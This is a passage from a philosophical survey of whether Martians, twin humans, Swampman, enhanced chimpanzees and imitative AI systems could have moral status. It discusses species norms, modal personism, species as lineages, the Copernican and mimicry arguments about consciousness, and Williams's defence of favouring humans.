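Oderberg uses an imaginary alien named Glog to test the claim that all rational animals are human. Glog has three heads full of liquid hydrogen, twelve tentacles and a body of clay, and it feeds on helium. It speaks in microwave pulses, which humans could build a device to detect. Since Glog can reason, plan and wonder about its own death, Oderberg counts it as human. He compares the difference between Glog and *Homo sapiens* to the difference between a Chihuahua and a Great Dane. He also thinks differences of degree never create a new species, so a much cleverer rational animal would be human too. On his view, if technologically enhanced people tried to subjugate everyone else, the result would be a civil war.

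If Oderberg is right, even the humans-only view gives full status to a Martian like Glog. But "human" then seems to mean little more than "animal that can reason". On this view, Glog is human because it can reason, whatever its body, genes or ancestry. For healthy adults, at least, this account based on kind gives the same answers as one based on the capacity to reason.

The two accounts still differ over impaired individuals. Oderberg accepts that injury or deformity may leave a rational animal unable to communicate, which makes it harder to identify it as one. We would naturally point to an impaired human's parents, genes or bodily form, but Oderberg gives ancestry no role and genes only an indirect one, and the example of Glog shows that a rational animal need not look like us. Oderberg could answer that bodily structure is still part of what an organism is, and that a damaged human brain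 is recognisably an organ for reasoning. This answer is more convincing for someone with a brain injury than for an infant whose higher brain never formed.

### The Superchimp

McMahan's best-known case against species norms appears in his book *The Ethics of Killing*. He aimed it at a theory of misfortune, which he calls the Species Norm Account. On this theory, whether a life is fortunate depends on how it compares with what is normal for the individual's species. The theory explains why people pity a human with the mental powers of a dog but do not pity the dog. Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, sets out the case, which runs as follows:

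1. The Superchimp, who has the mental powers of a ten-year-old child, loses them and lives contentedly among ordinary chimpanzees.
2. The Species Norm Account implies that the loss was a misfortune but that his present condition is not an unfortunate one, because he is once again a normal chimpanzee. A child who suffered the same decline would be in a tragic condition. McMahan finds this arbitrary, since both have fallen from the same height to the same level.
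3. Now suppose there are enough Superchimps to raise the median level of well-being possible for chimpanzees. Ordinary chimpanzees fall below the new norm, so the account implies that they have become unfortunate, although nothing has happened to them. McMahan calls this absurd.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the third step to moral status. Suppose there are 101 chimpanzees, and the median animal sets the species norm. If 50 are Superchimps, the median animal is still an ordinary chimpanzee. Enhancing one more makes the median animal a Superchimp, so chimpanzees now count as an intelligent species. On the intelligent-species view, the remaining 50 ordinary chimpanzees gain full moral status because another animal's brain changed.

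Classifying the Superchimps as a new species doesn't help. An impaired member of that species could have exactly the same mind as an ordinary chimpanzee and yet have a much higher status, only because we classified it differently.

In *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, Lloyd (2021) imagines gene editing that divides humanity into A-humans and B-humans, who can no longer interbreed. By coincidence, a mutation then leaves every A-human in the next generation, but only a few B-humans, with a severe, heritable cognitive impairment. If moral status depends on what is typical of a species, the impaired A-humans have a lower status than the impaired B-humans merely because so many A-humans have the impairment.

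McMahan also describes a case in which reasoning from kinds would make an individual worse off. Suppose all humans inherit original sin and deserve Hell unless Jesus saves them, but God leaves the sin out of one woman, who has never heard of Jesus. If an individual's treatment should follow the nature of her kind, she deserves Hell as much as anyone else. Most people would think a just God would judge her by whether she was actually sinful. A defender of this reasoning could say that belonging to a kind only ever raises an individual's standing, but would then have to explain why it never lowers it.

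The rational-nature view handles the Superchimps and the A-humans better than the intelligent-species view does. A being's nature, in Boethius's sense, does not depend on the average abilities of its species, so enhancing 51 chimpanzees would not change the nature of the other 50. The impaired A-humans would still be rational beings even though a mutation had blocked their development. This works only if a being can have a rational nature without the mental capacities that normally reveal it.

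### What membership requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a dilemma about what it takes to belong to an intelligent kind. If members must be able to become intelligent at some point, the kind excludes many severely impaired humans, whom the account was meant to include. If members need only something like the right genes, these humans belong even when other genes or the environment prevent those genes from having their usual effect. But having such genes does not seem to matter morally.

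Jaquet's *What's Wrong with Speciesism* supports the second half of the dilemma with a general principle. The principle is that two beings should receive equal consideration for their equal interests if they differ only in "merely biological" properties, such as skin colour, sex and body shape. Jaquet calls a property merely biological if a being has it because it has a body and the property entails nothing about the being's mind. He counts species membership as merely biological, so it could not raise an impaired human above an animal with the same interests. McMahan (2000) had similarly argued in *Animal Ethics* that a shared body shape could hardly be what separates humans morally from animals.

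McMahan adds that defenders of the nature-of-the-kind argument seem to concede that being human is not enough to give someone a high status. If it were, they would not need to mention that typical humans can reason. They mention it because reason is what plainly matters. But a trait that is only typical of a kind does not become part of an individual's nature just because the individual meets the conditions for membership.

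Lee and George could answer that we already recognise capacities people can't use. Nobody thinks that a patient under anaesthetic has lost the capacity to reason. On their view, an impaired human also has this capacity, but something blocks its use. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the patient's brain still has the structures that support reasoning, and a healthy baby's brain is developing them. If an impaired person's brain never had them and never will, it is hard to say what the basic capacity consists of. A follower of Aristotle will say that it consists of a nature, which explains why healthy members of the kind develop such brains. Critics see no reason to believe in such a nature, and the dispute is largely about whether it exists.

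McMahan accepts that the argument from kinds would be unnecessary if every human had a soul, no animal did, and having a soul gave its owner a high moral status. But he doubts that anyone can say when souls appeared in evolution, or what happens to a soul when an embryo splits into twins. Appealing to souls would also leave humans unsure of Martians' moral status, because Martians' behaviour might not show whether they had souls.

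### Other defences of kinds

Grau thinks McMahan's idea of a species is too thin, because people who protest that "we are all human beings" are using a richer everyday concept, partly biological and partly ethical, rather than making a point about genes. Cora Diamond and other philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein argue that a person without the capacity to reason still has a human life to lead, and has suffered a terrible deprivation within it.

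Grau therefore accepts the supposedly absurd results of the Superchimp case. The chimpanzee who lost his powers is deprived compared with what he could have been, but not compared with his species, while the child is deprived in both ways. As for the shifting norm, Grau imagines a future in which humans have become far more intelligent and one child is born with the intelligence normal today. It would not be absurd to call that child tragically deprived. Grau points out that McMahan allows comparisons with a person's nation, social class or peers when judging how fortunate a life is, and asks why he should exclude only species.

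This is a good defence of using species norms to measure misfortune, but a much weaker defence of basing moral status on them. Grau says that the two questions are separate. Someone could believe that an impaired Martian had suffered a tragedy, and feel a special reason to help it, without thinking that killing it would be as wrong as killing a healthy Martian.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum's view of moral status with an analogy to learning the piano. A beginner who slowly presses the right keys, guided by the aim of mastering the instrument, is doing an incomplete version of what a pianist does rather than simply playing badly. Similarly, a baby who plays a game of taking turns to smile is doing an incomplete version of following a rule, guided by a parent's aim of raising a reasoning adult.

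A severely impaired human may be unable to develop advanced mental capacities, but Jaworska and Tannenbaum argue that this aim can still guide a carer in choosing the next best thing. They think this is reasonable because a human flourishes fully only by developing such capacities. A dog can flourish without them, so a dog playing the same game as an impaired human is not doing an incomplete version of reasoning. Impaired Martians would qualify for the same moral status if they had carers who could guide them in this way and if developing such capacities were part of a Martian's flourishing.

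This proposal attributes a relevant capacity to impaired individuals themselves, which makes it more promising than an appeal to species membership alone. But it still relies on a claim about what counts as flourishing for a member of the species, and critics of species norms may ask why that claim applies to someone who could never develop advanced capacities. It also shows only that impaired humans have a higher status than dogs, which may be less than full status.

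In political theory, Fasel's *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* (submitted in 2025) defends an account that ties rights to species membership. Fasel denies that the account reflects a "human-first mindset" or reinforces existing species privileges. Proponents of the intelligent-species view could defend it similarly, since it treats Martians and humans alike.

### Beings who could have been persons

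Kagan proposes that a being's status depends partly on what it could have been. This offers a way around the dilemma because it does not rely on the typical member of a species. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (2015), Kagan calls the view *modal personism* and suggests that most people already hold it. For Kagan, a person is a being that is self-conscious and at least minimally rational, and a *modal person* is a being that is not a person but could have been one. On this view, a modal person has a higher status than an animal with a similar mind.

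According to Lloyd, modal personhood comes in degrees in Kagan's 2019 book. An individual's modal personhood is stronger the less the world would have had to differ for that individual to be a person. Someone impaired by an accident is a strong modal person. Lloyd's dog Fido is a very weak one, because he could have been a person only in a world with advanced gene therapy for dogs. The impaired A-humans are strong modal persons, since only an unlikely mutation stopped them from developing normally.

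On this view, an impaired Martian and an impaired human who both narrowly missed being able to reason have the same claim to a higher status. Their species matters only as evidence of what they could have been.

McMahan and DeGrazia both replied to Kagan's original article. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan doubts that many impaired humans could have been persons. He thinks each of us is essentially a conscious mind, so nothing without the capacity for consciousness could have been one of us. Most severe impairments arise before a fetus becomes conscious. On his theory, no individual with the potential to become a person existed before the impairment in these cases, so the resulting human could never have been a person. McMahan admits that this theory of identity is controversial, and anyone who thinks we are human organisms can reject the objection.

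His objection about potential does not depend on that theory. In 2015, Kagan defined modal persons as those who could have been persons but no longer can be. By that definition, a healthy newborn is not a modal person, because it can still become a person, but an infant born without a higher brain could be one. McMahan finds it impossible to believe that this infant has a higher status than the healthy one. If potential persons also count, a fetus late in pregnancy may be closer to being a person than a severely impaired adult is. Its interests would then matter more than the adult's comparable interests, which most people would find hard to accept.

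DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, asks why a mere possibility should affect moral status. If a kicker in American football narrowly misses a field goal, the fans may regret it more than a wild miss, but the team still gets no points. Similarly, we may deeply regret that an impaired human never became a person, yet not think that the lost possibility raises the human's moral status.

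DeGrazia also compares two infants who lack the brain structures needed for consciousness, one because of an accident in the womb and the other because of its genes. If an individual could not have begun life with different genes, only the first infant could have been a person, so only the first would have a higher status. DeGrazia finds this difference in status implausible.

Kagan's later version avoids parts of these objections. Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, explains that in this version, what an individual could have been raises its status only if its actual capacities already give it some. Neither of DeGrazia's infants can feel or want anything, so neither has any status. Kagan also gives weight to potential, which protects healthy newborns. He is inclined to think that the same individual could have had different genes from the start, so he can say that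 a conscious infant with a genetic impairment could have been a person too.

Both critics also ask what modal personism implies if scientists learn to enhance animals. McMahan imagines a gene sequence that makes a dog's brain grow new tissue, so that its mental powers increase noticeably every month until it becomes a person. It would be the same dog throughout, just as a newborn and the adult it becomes are the same individual. If that treatment existed, ordinary dogs could become persons. DeGrazia points out that, under modal personism, these dogs would then have a higher status than humans whose genes made it impossible for them ever to be persons.

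Kagan can say that dogs are only weak modal persons while such treatment remains a remote possibility. But as the treatment became more common, a gradual form of the Superchimp problem would arise, because personhood would become a closer possibility for every untreated dog, raising the dog's status without any change in its mind.

The most promising explanation of why possibilities should matter appeals to luck. Lloyd considers the idea that bad luck should not be able to take away nearly all of someone's moral status, and replies with an example of two poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth, while the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but this doesn't give that child a stronger claim to help.

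The appeal to luck also doesn't explain why possibilities only raise status. Lloyd imagines a dog, Romulus, who is born with human intelligence through a genetic fluke. Kagan thinks Romulus should have the status his intelligence gives him, even though he could easily have been an ordinary dog. If bad luck can't greatly lower an individual's status, we still need to explain why good luck can greatly raise it.

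Other philosophers have also looked for a deeper justification. Doran Smolkin, in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, defends the version of modal personism he thinks is best and answers several problems, but raises others he thinks are harder. Adam Roberts, in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that anyone will find a justification beyond the intuition that modal personhood matters. Kagan was not confident that anyone could adequately defend the view.

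## Whether a different origin matters

Martians and twin humans have a different origin from humans, and this might matter for either of two reasons. Origin might itself give a being moral status or take it away, just as a banknote is genuine because of who printed it and even a perfect copy is a forgery. Or origin might be evidence of what a being has inside, such as whether it can feel anything. Similarly, only a mushroom's poison does harm, but where the mushroom grew may help us tell whether it is poisonous.

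The first reason is closely connected with species, because on a widely held view belonging to a species is itself a matter of origin.

### Species as lineages

The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull developed this view in the 1970s. In *A Matter of Individuality*, Hull (1978) argues that a species is a historical entity with a location in space and time, not a class of similar organisms. Gold is a class. *What is an individual* points out that an atom with the right atomic number is gold whether it comes from Earth or Andromeda. A species is more like a single, very large organism, whose parts belong to it because they are connected to one another, not because they are alike.

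The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* gives Hull's main argument for this:

1. Species are the things that evolve by natural selection.
2. Selection can turn a rare trait into a common one only if parents pass the trait on to their offspring.
3. Parents can do this only if each generation physically produces the next.
4. So a species must be a continuous line of descent.

Species membership then depends on descent, as family membership does. A boy's best friend may look exactly like him without being his brother. Twin humans would have the same genes and thoughts as us but would not share our ancestry, so they would not be *Homo sapiens*. Descent is also sufficient for membership, so a child of human parents is human even if she is born without any capacity for reason.

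Some philosophers reject this verdict on twin humans. *On the Metaphysics of Species* (Crane 2004) describes a dispute between Hull and a critic, Schwartz. Schwartz claimed that we would count beings genetically indistinguishable from us as *Homo sapiens* even if they had evolved on a distant planet or come from a laboratory that used no human DNA. Hull answered with the principle of monophyly, which most taxonomists accept. It requires the members of a biological group to share a single origin, so if the same genes evolved twice, there would be two species.

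Crane thinks this answer is inconclusive. Taxonomists may find monophyly convenient only because the same genes almost never evolve twice. If genes often did, biologists might want to say that the dodo had evolved several times. She also finds a gap in the argument from evolution. A species needs continuous descent to evolve, but it does not follow that all its members belong to one line, just as not every car has fuel even though cars need it to run.

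In Crane's view, the answer depends on how we define a species, and biologists have more than twenty definitions. Twin humans would count as human under a definition by genes but not under one by ancestry. A definition by interbreeding is harder to apply, because humans and twin humans could presumably have children together but never have. Biological practice mostly supports Hull's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, taxonomists treat species primarily as lineages. Groups based on similarity alone, such as males or tree-nesting animals, are real biological kinds but not species.

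If Hull is right, moral status based on species is based on ancestry. Under the humans-only view, a twin human would then have less than full status, even though no examination of her body or mind could distinguish her from a human. Defenders of that view could include her by defining humanity by DNA instead, but they would have to explain why a particular set of genes matters morally, apart from the mind it helps to produce.

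Ancestry has a similar weakness. The philosopher Samir Okasha accepts that descent determines which species an organism belongs to, but denies that it explains the traits typical of the species. The organism's genes and the environment in which it develops explain those traits. So if Okasha is right, the humans-only view bases moral status on a fact that does not explain why humans can reason or love.

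### Two principles against discrimination

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose two principles under which neither material nor origin matters in itself. Both compare two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination holds that they have the same moral status if they differ only in *substrate*, the material that realises their minds. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination holds the same if they differ only in how they came into existence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had thinking machines in mind, but the second principle applies exactly to a twin human.

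They compare rejecting the first principle to racism, since a being's material lacks moral significance for the same reason that skin colour does. Bostrom (2001) had already made this comparison in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*. To defend the second, they point out that people once thought moral status depended on bloodline or caste, a view that few people now defend. They do not believe that in vitro fertilisation affects a child's status, and even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other.

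Origin can still matter through its effects. If a procedure during pregnancy causes a fetus to develop without a brain, the resulting child has a different moral status from a healthy child because it has no mind. A child with the same condition from natural causes would have the same status.

The examples of caste and cloning are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all involve people of human descent. Someone who thinks human descent decides moral status, perhaps because all humans descend from Adam, can agree that differences among the descendants are irrelevant. The twin human is a better test because she has no human ancestors. The case for giving her equal status is that nobody can name anything else she lacks, and that lowering her moral status on discovering her origin would seem as cruel as doing so to the people in Schwitzgebel and Garza's story who turn out to have been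 built as infants.

The principles are also narrower than they may seem. Neither applies to a Martian that sees ultraviolet light, because its experience differs from a human's. To include the Martian, we have to add that such differences do not matter as long as the important capacities are equal, which again relies on the argument from equal capacities. And the principles do not settle whether an unusual origin could prevent a being from having those capacities.

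### Swampman

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the change. Yet Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise anyone, since he had never met anyone. He also thought that Swampman had no thoughts and meant nothing by the sounds he made.

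In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) distinguishes two histories that Swampman lacks. She had published her own version of the case in 1984. One of the two is a personal history. A man's thoughts are about his wife partly because she helped to cause them. If someone secretly moved him to a planet with an exact double of his wife, he would react to the double just as he had to his wife. His present abilities would not settle which woman he had in mind, and Millikan thinks only history could.

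The other is an evolutionary history. Millikan holds that something is an eye or a thought only if it has the right purpose, and that such purposes come from evolution. An organ that focuses light in order to warm an animal's eggs is not an eye. Swampman's brain neither evolved nor grew from anything that did, so on this view it is not *for* anything. If it would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking. Since there is no correct or incorrect way to use it, Millikan concludes that Swampman thinks neither truly nor falsely, and so does not think at all.

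If Swampman's origin leaves him unable to think, and full moral status requires thought, then he would lack full status, although nobody could tell him from Davidson. His origin would matter because it left him without that capacity. Whether this conflicts with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principles depends on what "functionality" means. Swampman has the same functionality as Davidson if the word means what a system does, but not if it includes what the system's parts are for.

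Davidson and Millikan require a thinker to have a history, but it need not be a human one. Martians meet both philosophers' requirements, because their brains evolved by natural selection and each Martian grew up among the things it thinks about. The same is true of twin humans.

One part of Millikan's argument is less favourable to Martians. She holds that belief and desire are kinds formed in the same way as the kind *human*, whose members are united by common descent. If so, Martians might have no beliefs in this sense, only states that played the same role. It is hard to see what they would lose, since traits with separate origins can serve the same function, as the wings of bats and bees do.

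Swampman is also a problem for the intelligent-species view, because he belongs to no species if species are lineages. If the lightning had duplicated a severely impaired human instead of Davidson, the original would have full moral status on this view, as a member of an intelligent species, but the duplicate would not, even though their brains would be exactly the same.

Some philosophers think it obvious that Swampman would have thoughts. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls them "Swampman intuitionists" and proposes a compromise between their view and theories on which mental content depends on history. The compromise still requires a mental state's content to depend on structures whose reason for persisting gives them a function. A newly formed brain might meet that requirement fairly soon if its parts survived because of what they did for the rest of the body.

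Another reply is that the dispute is about words. Millikan discusses William James's story of campers who argued over whether one of them had "gone around" a squirrel that kept to the far side of a tree trunk. The man had been north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but never behind it. Going around something usually involves both, so when only one is true we have to choose whether to use the phrase. Thinking also normally involves two things, a history and certain inner workings, and Swampman has only the workings.

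Millikan denies that the dispute is merely verbal. Psychologists can learn about all humans by studying a few, because descent and natural selection keep humans alike. No such process connects Swampman with humans, so in her view no science of psychology could cover both. This is a reasonable point about science, but it seems a poor basis for deciding whether we may kill him. He would beg for his life as Davidson would, and his inner workings would be the same. A theory of what thoughts are about also doesn't settle whether a burn would hurt him, and that is what matters if moral status rests on sentience.

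The moral conclusion becomes stranger over time. Swampman could start to build a personal history by making friends of his own. If that history was all he lacked, killing him on his first day might be a minor matter and killing him a year later might be murder, even though his brain worked equally well on both days. If thought also requires an evolutionary history, he could apparently live among those friends for decades without ever having a thought.

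### The Copernican argument

According to the second claim, a Martian's origin has no moral importance of its own but may help us judge whether the Martian has feelings or experiences. A species without them might have a lower moral status than humans, or none. We have no agreed theory of consciousness that we could use to check. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* that we should nevertheless assume by default that intelligent aliens are conscious.

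They call a being *behaviourally sophisticated* if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. These words refer only to patterns of behaviour, as when biologists speak of communication among bacteria, so the definition does not assume that the being has a mind. Aliens that cooperated, exchanged complex signals and flew spacecraft as good as ours would qualify. The argument can then be set out in four steps:

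1. Behaviourally sophisticated species are not extremely rare. At least a thousand have evolved or will evolve in the observable universe, which is about one for every billion galaxies.
2. Humans are not specially privileged among them with respect to consciousness.
3. If some of these species are conscious and others are not, there should be some striking difference between the two groups.
4. So, without specific grounds for doubt, we may assume that any behaviourally sophisticated being is conscious.

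Premise 2 adapts a principle from cosmology, that we should not assume we occupy a special place in the universe without evidence. If only one species in a thousand were conscious, humans would be extraordinarily lucky to be that one. The argument also needs premise 3, because premise 2 allows for moderate luck. If a tenth of the species were conscious, it would not be very surprising that humans were among them.

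One objection is that everything is special in some way, just as any five cards make an unlikely poker hand. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that a royal flush is still striking in a way that a mixed hand is not, and that consciousness is striking too, since some philosophers consider it the most valuable thing in the universe. Another objection is that the result depends on the comparison group. For instance, humans are very unusual among things that contain carbon. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that the principle applies only where we lack evidence, and we already know that lumps of coal are not conscious.

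A more serious worry is that only a conscious being can notice that it is conscious. If 999 of the thousand species had no experiences, members of the remaining species would still find themselves conscious, so our own consciousness may be weak evidence about the others. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest counting anything that behaves like an observer as an observer, which keeps the species without experiences in the comparison. But a critic can still ask why we should reason as though we might have belonged to one of those species.

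Premise 3 avoids this worry because it does not depend on luck. It also matters more if intelligent species are rare. If humans and Martians were the only two that ever existed, being the conscious one would be no more remarkable than winning a coin toss. But it would still be odd for only one to be conscious if they did not differ in any important way.

Contrary evidence can override the assumption of consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober would doubt that aliens were conscious if the aliens showed no sign of flexible learning or turned out to be solid wood inside.

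### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober think that we should not assume a robot is conscious if its makers designed it to imitate us, even if it greets us as warmly as a Martian does. They base this on a general account of mimicry, which involves a *model*, a *mimic* and a *receiver*. The model has an observable trait, S1, which normally indicates some further feature, F. The mimic has a similar observable trait, S2.

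| | Butterflies | A talking toy |
|---|---|---|
| S1, the model's observable trait | The monarch's wing pattern | A person's "hello" |
| F, what S1 normally indicates | Being toxic | An intention to greet |
| S2, the mimic's observable trait | The viceroy's similar pattern | The toy's "hello" |
| Receiver | A bird that might eat it | A child |

The best explanation of S2 is how receivers react to its resemblance to S1. Viceroys evolved their pattern because birds avoid butterflies that look like monarchs, and this would be so whether or not viceroys were toxic themselves. The argument about machines has two premises:

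1. In cases of mimicry, S2 is not normally enough to show that the mimic has F.
2. An important range of AI systems mimic features that indicate consciousness in humans.
3. So we cannot infer that these systems are conscious from those features.

Premise 1 follows fairly directly from the account of mimicry. For premise 2, Schwitzgebel and Pober point to the first stage of training for large language models, which selects only for similarity to human text. If the texts had been different and the world the same, the models would produce different answers. Later training can also reward true answers and success at tasks, which makes the models less like pure mimics. Schwitzgebel and Pober think the first stage is still the main reason the models' output resembles ours, but they accept that the argument would not apply to a system trained mainly by interacting with the world. Premise 2 therefore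 weakens as that kind of training accounts for more of a system's output.

The same behaviour can thus support different conclusions. Suppose a Martian and an imitative robot both seem pleased to meet us. We can explain the robot's behaviour without supposing that it feels pleasure, because its makers designed it to imitate humans for the effect this would have. We can't explain the Martian's behaviour this way, because its ways of communicating evolved among Martians, without humans to imitate or influence. Even a Martian who had learned English from our radio broadcasts need not be merely imitating us, since children also learn words by imitation but then use them to express what they know and want.

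The robot's consciousness is in doubt because the robot is a mimic, not because it is artificial. Aliens might send out robotic probes that could explore, communicate and repair themselves, and Schwitzgebel and Pober would not expect these to be mimics. An alien animal that had evolved to imitate conscious beings would be a mimic. Swampman is not one, since his resemblance to Davidson is a coincidence, like a cloud's resemblance to a dog. Schwitzgebel and Pober also think it highly plausible that if a robot and an alien were alike in everything that matters for consciousness, either both would be conscious or neither would. History affects what we are justified in believing because we do not know what matters for consciousness.

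The mimicry argument removes one reason to think a mimic is conscious, but it doesn't show that the mimic isn't. Mimicry might even produce the feature being imitated, if the receiver was hard enough to fool. For example, the obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. So the more demanding the imitation, the less the argument should count against a being.

The two arguments also seem to conflict. If imitative machines are behaviourally sophisticated but not conscious, then humans are special among behaviourally sophisticated beings after all. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest that such mimics may be rare in the universe, that we could leave them out of the comparison, or that we could stay undecided about whether they are conscious. Leaving them out is reasonable, because we have a separate explanation of why they resemble conscious beings. But then we can apply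 the argument to a Martian only if we may assume that it is not a mimic. Schwitzgebel and Pober think we may, since mimicry arises only under special conditions.

### Consciousness in other materials

A critic could still say that humans and Martians differ in an important way, because humans have neurons and Martians may not. Pober and Schwitzgebel argue in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* that consciousness does not require our particular biology. They start from the claim that at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species exist over the whole history of the universe. They add that these species have substantially different substrates, and that some of those with different substrates are conscious. It follows that consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

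The figure of a thousand is meant to be cautious. In one survey, scientists' median estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy at some point in the galaxy's lifetime. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so a thousand is roughly a billionth of the total implied by that estimate. However, some astrobiologists think that Earth may have the only technological civilisation, and the argument fails if they are right.

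The evidence for different substrates comes from chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, but researchers have found thousands of other sets that would work about as well by certain measures. Silicon almost certainly could not replace carbon as the backbone of life's large molecules, but it could play a smaller role, especially in sulphuric acid, which is found in the clouds of Venus. Pober and Schwitzgebel count a substrate as substantially different if its basic chemical building blocks differ from ours. A creature could meet this requirement and still have a carbon-based body and something like a brain.

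The last premise relies on the Copernican principle. Suppose that a fifth of the thousand species are conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason to expect all two hundred to share our chemistry, since species with a different chemistry would behave in equally sophisticated ways.

The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block argue the opposing case. They criticise an older argument in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so at the end she still says that she is conscious and has noticed no difference. If we believe her, a silicon brain can be conscious.

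The critics reply that no chip could do exactly the same job. The timing of a neuron's signals depends on the lengths of its fibres. The neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals, and nitric oxide passes through the membrane to affect structures inside the cell. Blood flow and supporting cells matter too. Anything that reproduced all of this would probably have to be another biological neuron.

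Pober and Schwitzgebel accept this criticism and even grant that *humanlike* consciousness may require something very like a human brain. But they argue that it does not follow that every sort of consciousness does. Brains differ considerably even on Earth. In molluscs, for example, a single nerve fibre often carries signals both in and out, while vertebrate neurons usually have separate fibres for each.

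Block also argues that similarity to humans is the only sufficient ground for thinking that any other being is conscious. This directly challenges the Copernican argument, which relies on sophisticated behaviour instead. Block's rule is cautious, since humans are the only beings whose consciousness we know at first hand. But conscious Martians who followed the same rule would start from their own case and find no sufficient ground for thinking that humans were conscious. An observer from a third planet would have no reason to prefer either species' starting point.

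Schwitzgebel and Pober's principle also implies that human consciousness is not especially rich or good compared with that of other sophisticated species. This counts against ranking Martians lower because their experience is strange to us. But the principle does not show that Martians feel pain in particular. If moral status depends on the capacity to suffer, we would need more specific evidence, such as Martians nursing their wounds or giving up food to avoid injury.

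## Whether humans may favour their own species

Even if Martians reason and suffer as humans do, and their origin does not lower their moral status, humans might still be entitled to put other humans first. Parents put their own children first without believing that other people's children matter less, and some philosophers think that belonging to the same species gives humans a similar reason to favour one another.

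Critics call this favouritism *speciesism*. *Science and Speciesism* (Hopster, 2022) traces the word to the psychologist Richard Ryder, who thought of it in 1970 and intended the comparison with racism. Peter Singer made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argues that we should give equal consideration to similar interests, whatever the species of the being that has them. This does not mean treating every being alike, since a dog could not use a right to vote.

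### Williams's argument

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of favouring humans in a 2002 lecture at Princeton, published after his death as *The Human Prejudice* (2006).

Williams starts by denying that there is a cosmic point of view from which one species could rank above another. Renaissance Christians thought that humans mattered to the universe because God was concerned with them. In Williams's view, people who feel that human life is absurd because the universe is so large make a related mistake by thinking that humans have failed a test of cosmic importance, when there is no such test. Someone who favours humans need only claim that humans are important to humans.

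Singer and others object that preferring humans without a further reason is only a prejudice, like racism. Williams replies that racists have seldom treated race as a sufficient reason in itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. But "it's a human being" does seem to work as a reason without further support. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking about their mental powers.

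Williams also doubts that further reasons for favouring humans would help. Humans have language, literature and technology, but he finds it hard to see why this would entitle them to eat other animals, unless it is simply better that such things flourish, which would bring back the cosmic point of view. He makes the same objection to capacity accounts. If self-awareness and rationality matter because humans value them, being human could matter for the same reason, since humans value that too. If they matter because the world is simply better for containing them, the account again relies on the cosmic point of view.

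A capacity theorist can also answer that pain is bad for whoever feels it, and that a being with plans is worse off when someone wrecks them. These claims depend only on the points of view of the beings concerned, which Martians have too. Belonging to a species, however, does not by itself make anything good or bad for a being. So capacity accounts may explain why a being matters for its own sake without assuming a cosmic point of view.

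### The arrival of the aliens

According to Williams, the only moral question about animals is how humans should treat them, because animals cannot ask for a justification or argue back. He thinks this separates favouring humans from racism. A white man who thinks that the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. Intelligent aliens could argue back, and Williams says that a human who thought only about how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. He imagines several kinds of arrival:

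- Hostile aliens, like those in the film *Independence Day*, want to destroy humanity. Williams thinks this case is ethically easy, because humans will defend themselves.
- Disgusting aliens have faces that seem to seethe with worms. They are kind and want to live rather closely with humans, but they may also want to make the world more disgusting by human standards.
- Managerial aliens are fairly good-looking, benevolent and reasonable. They have run peaceful societies more successfully than humans have, and have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble. They will painlessly remove human prejudices and some of humanity's cultural peculiarities.

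Williams relies mainly on the case of the managerial aliens. He expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters calling on everyone to stand up for human beings. The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, much as a Basque separatist appeals to loyalty to the Basques. His main conclusion is that humans already have this ethical idea and use it whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They don't need to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth could appeal to loyalty to its own species.

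He then argues that collaborators may find it hard to stop halfway:

1. Collaborators rely on moral principles that they share with the aliens.
2. These principles may not protect human prejudices, in which case collaborators should let the aliens remove them.
3. The aliens might also conclude that humans will never reform, and that this part of the universe will improve only when they are gone.
4. Collaborators who refused to accept this could not be sure that their refusal was not another self-serving prejudice.

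Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?" He does not claim that wise aliens would want to remove humanity, or that collaborators would have to agree with them. He also accepts that shared principles might support a pact between the two species to leave each other alone.

The example shows that loyalty to one's species makes sense as a motive, but the resisters may not need it to justify resisting. A Kantian could say that nobody may remake the minds of rational beings without their consent. She would object just as strongly if humans did this to Martians, and a visitor from a third planet could agree with her. The argument is harder for utilitarians to answer, because they have no rule against sacrificing a species if doing so would have the best results.

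The example also makes humans the weaker side. Williams notices that many people distrust group loyalty in dominant groups but sympathise with it in subordinate ones. The call to "stand up for human beings" would be much less attractive if a human army landed on a planet of poorly armed Martians.

### Critics and defenders

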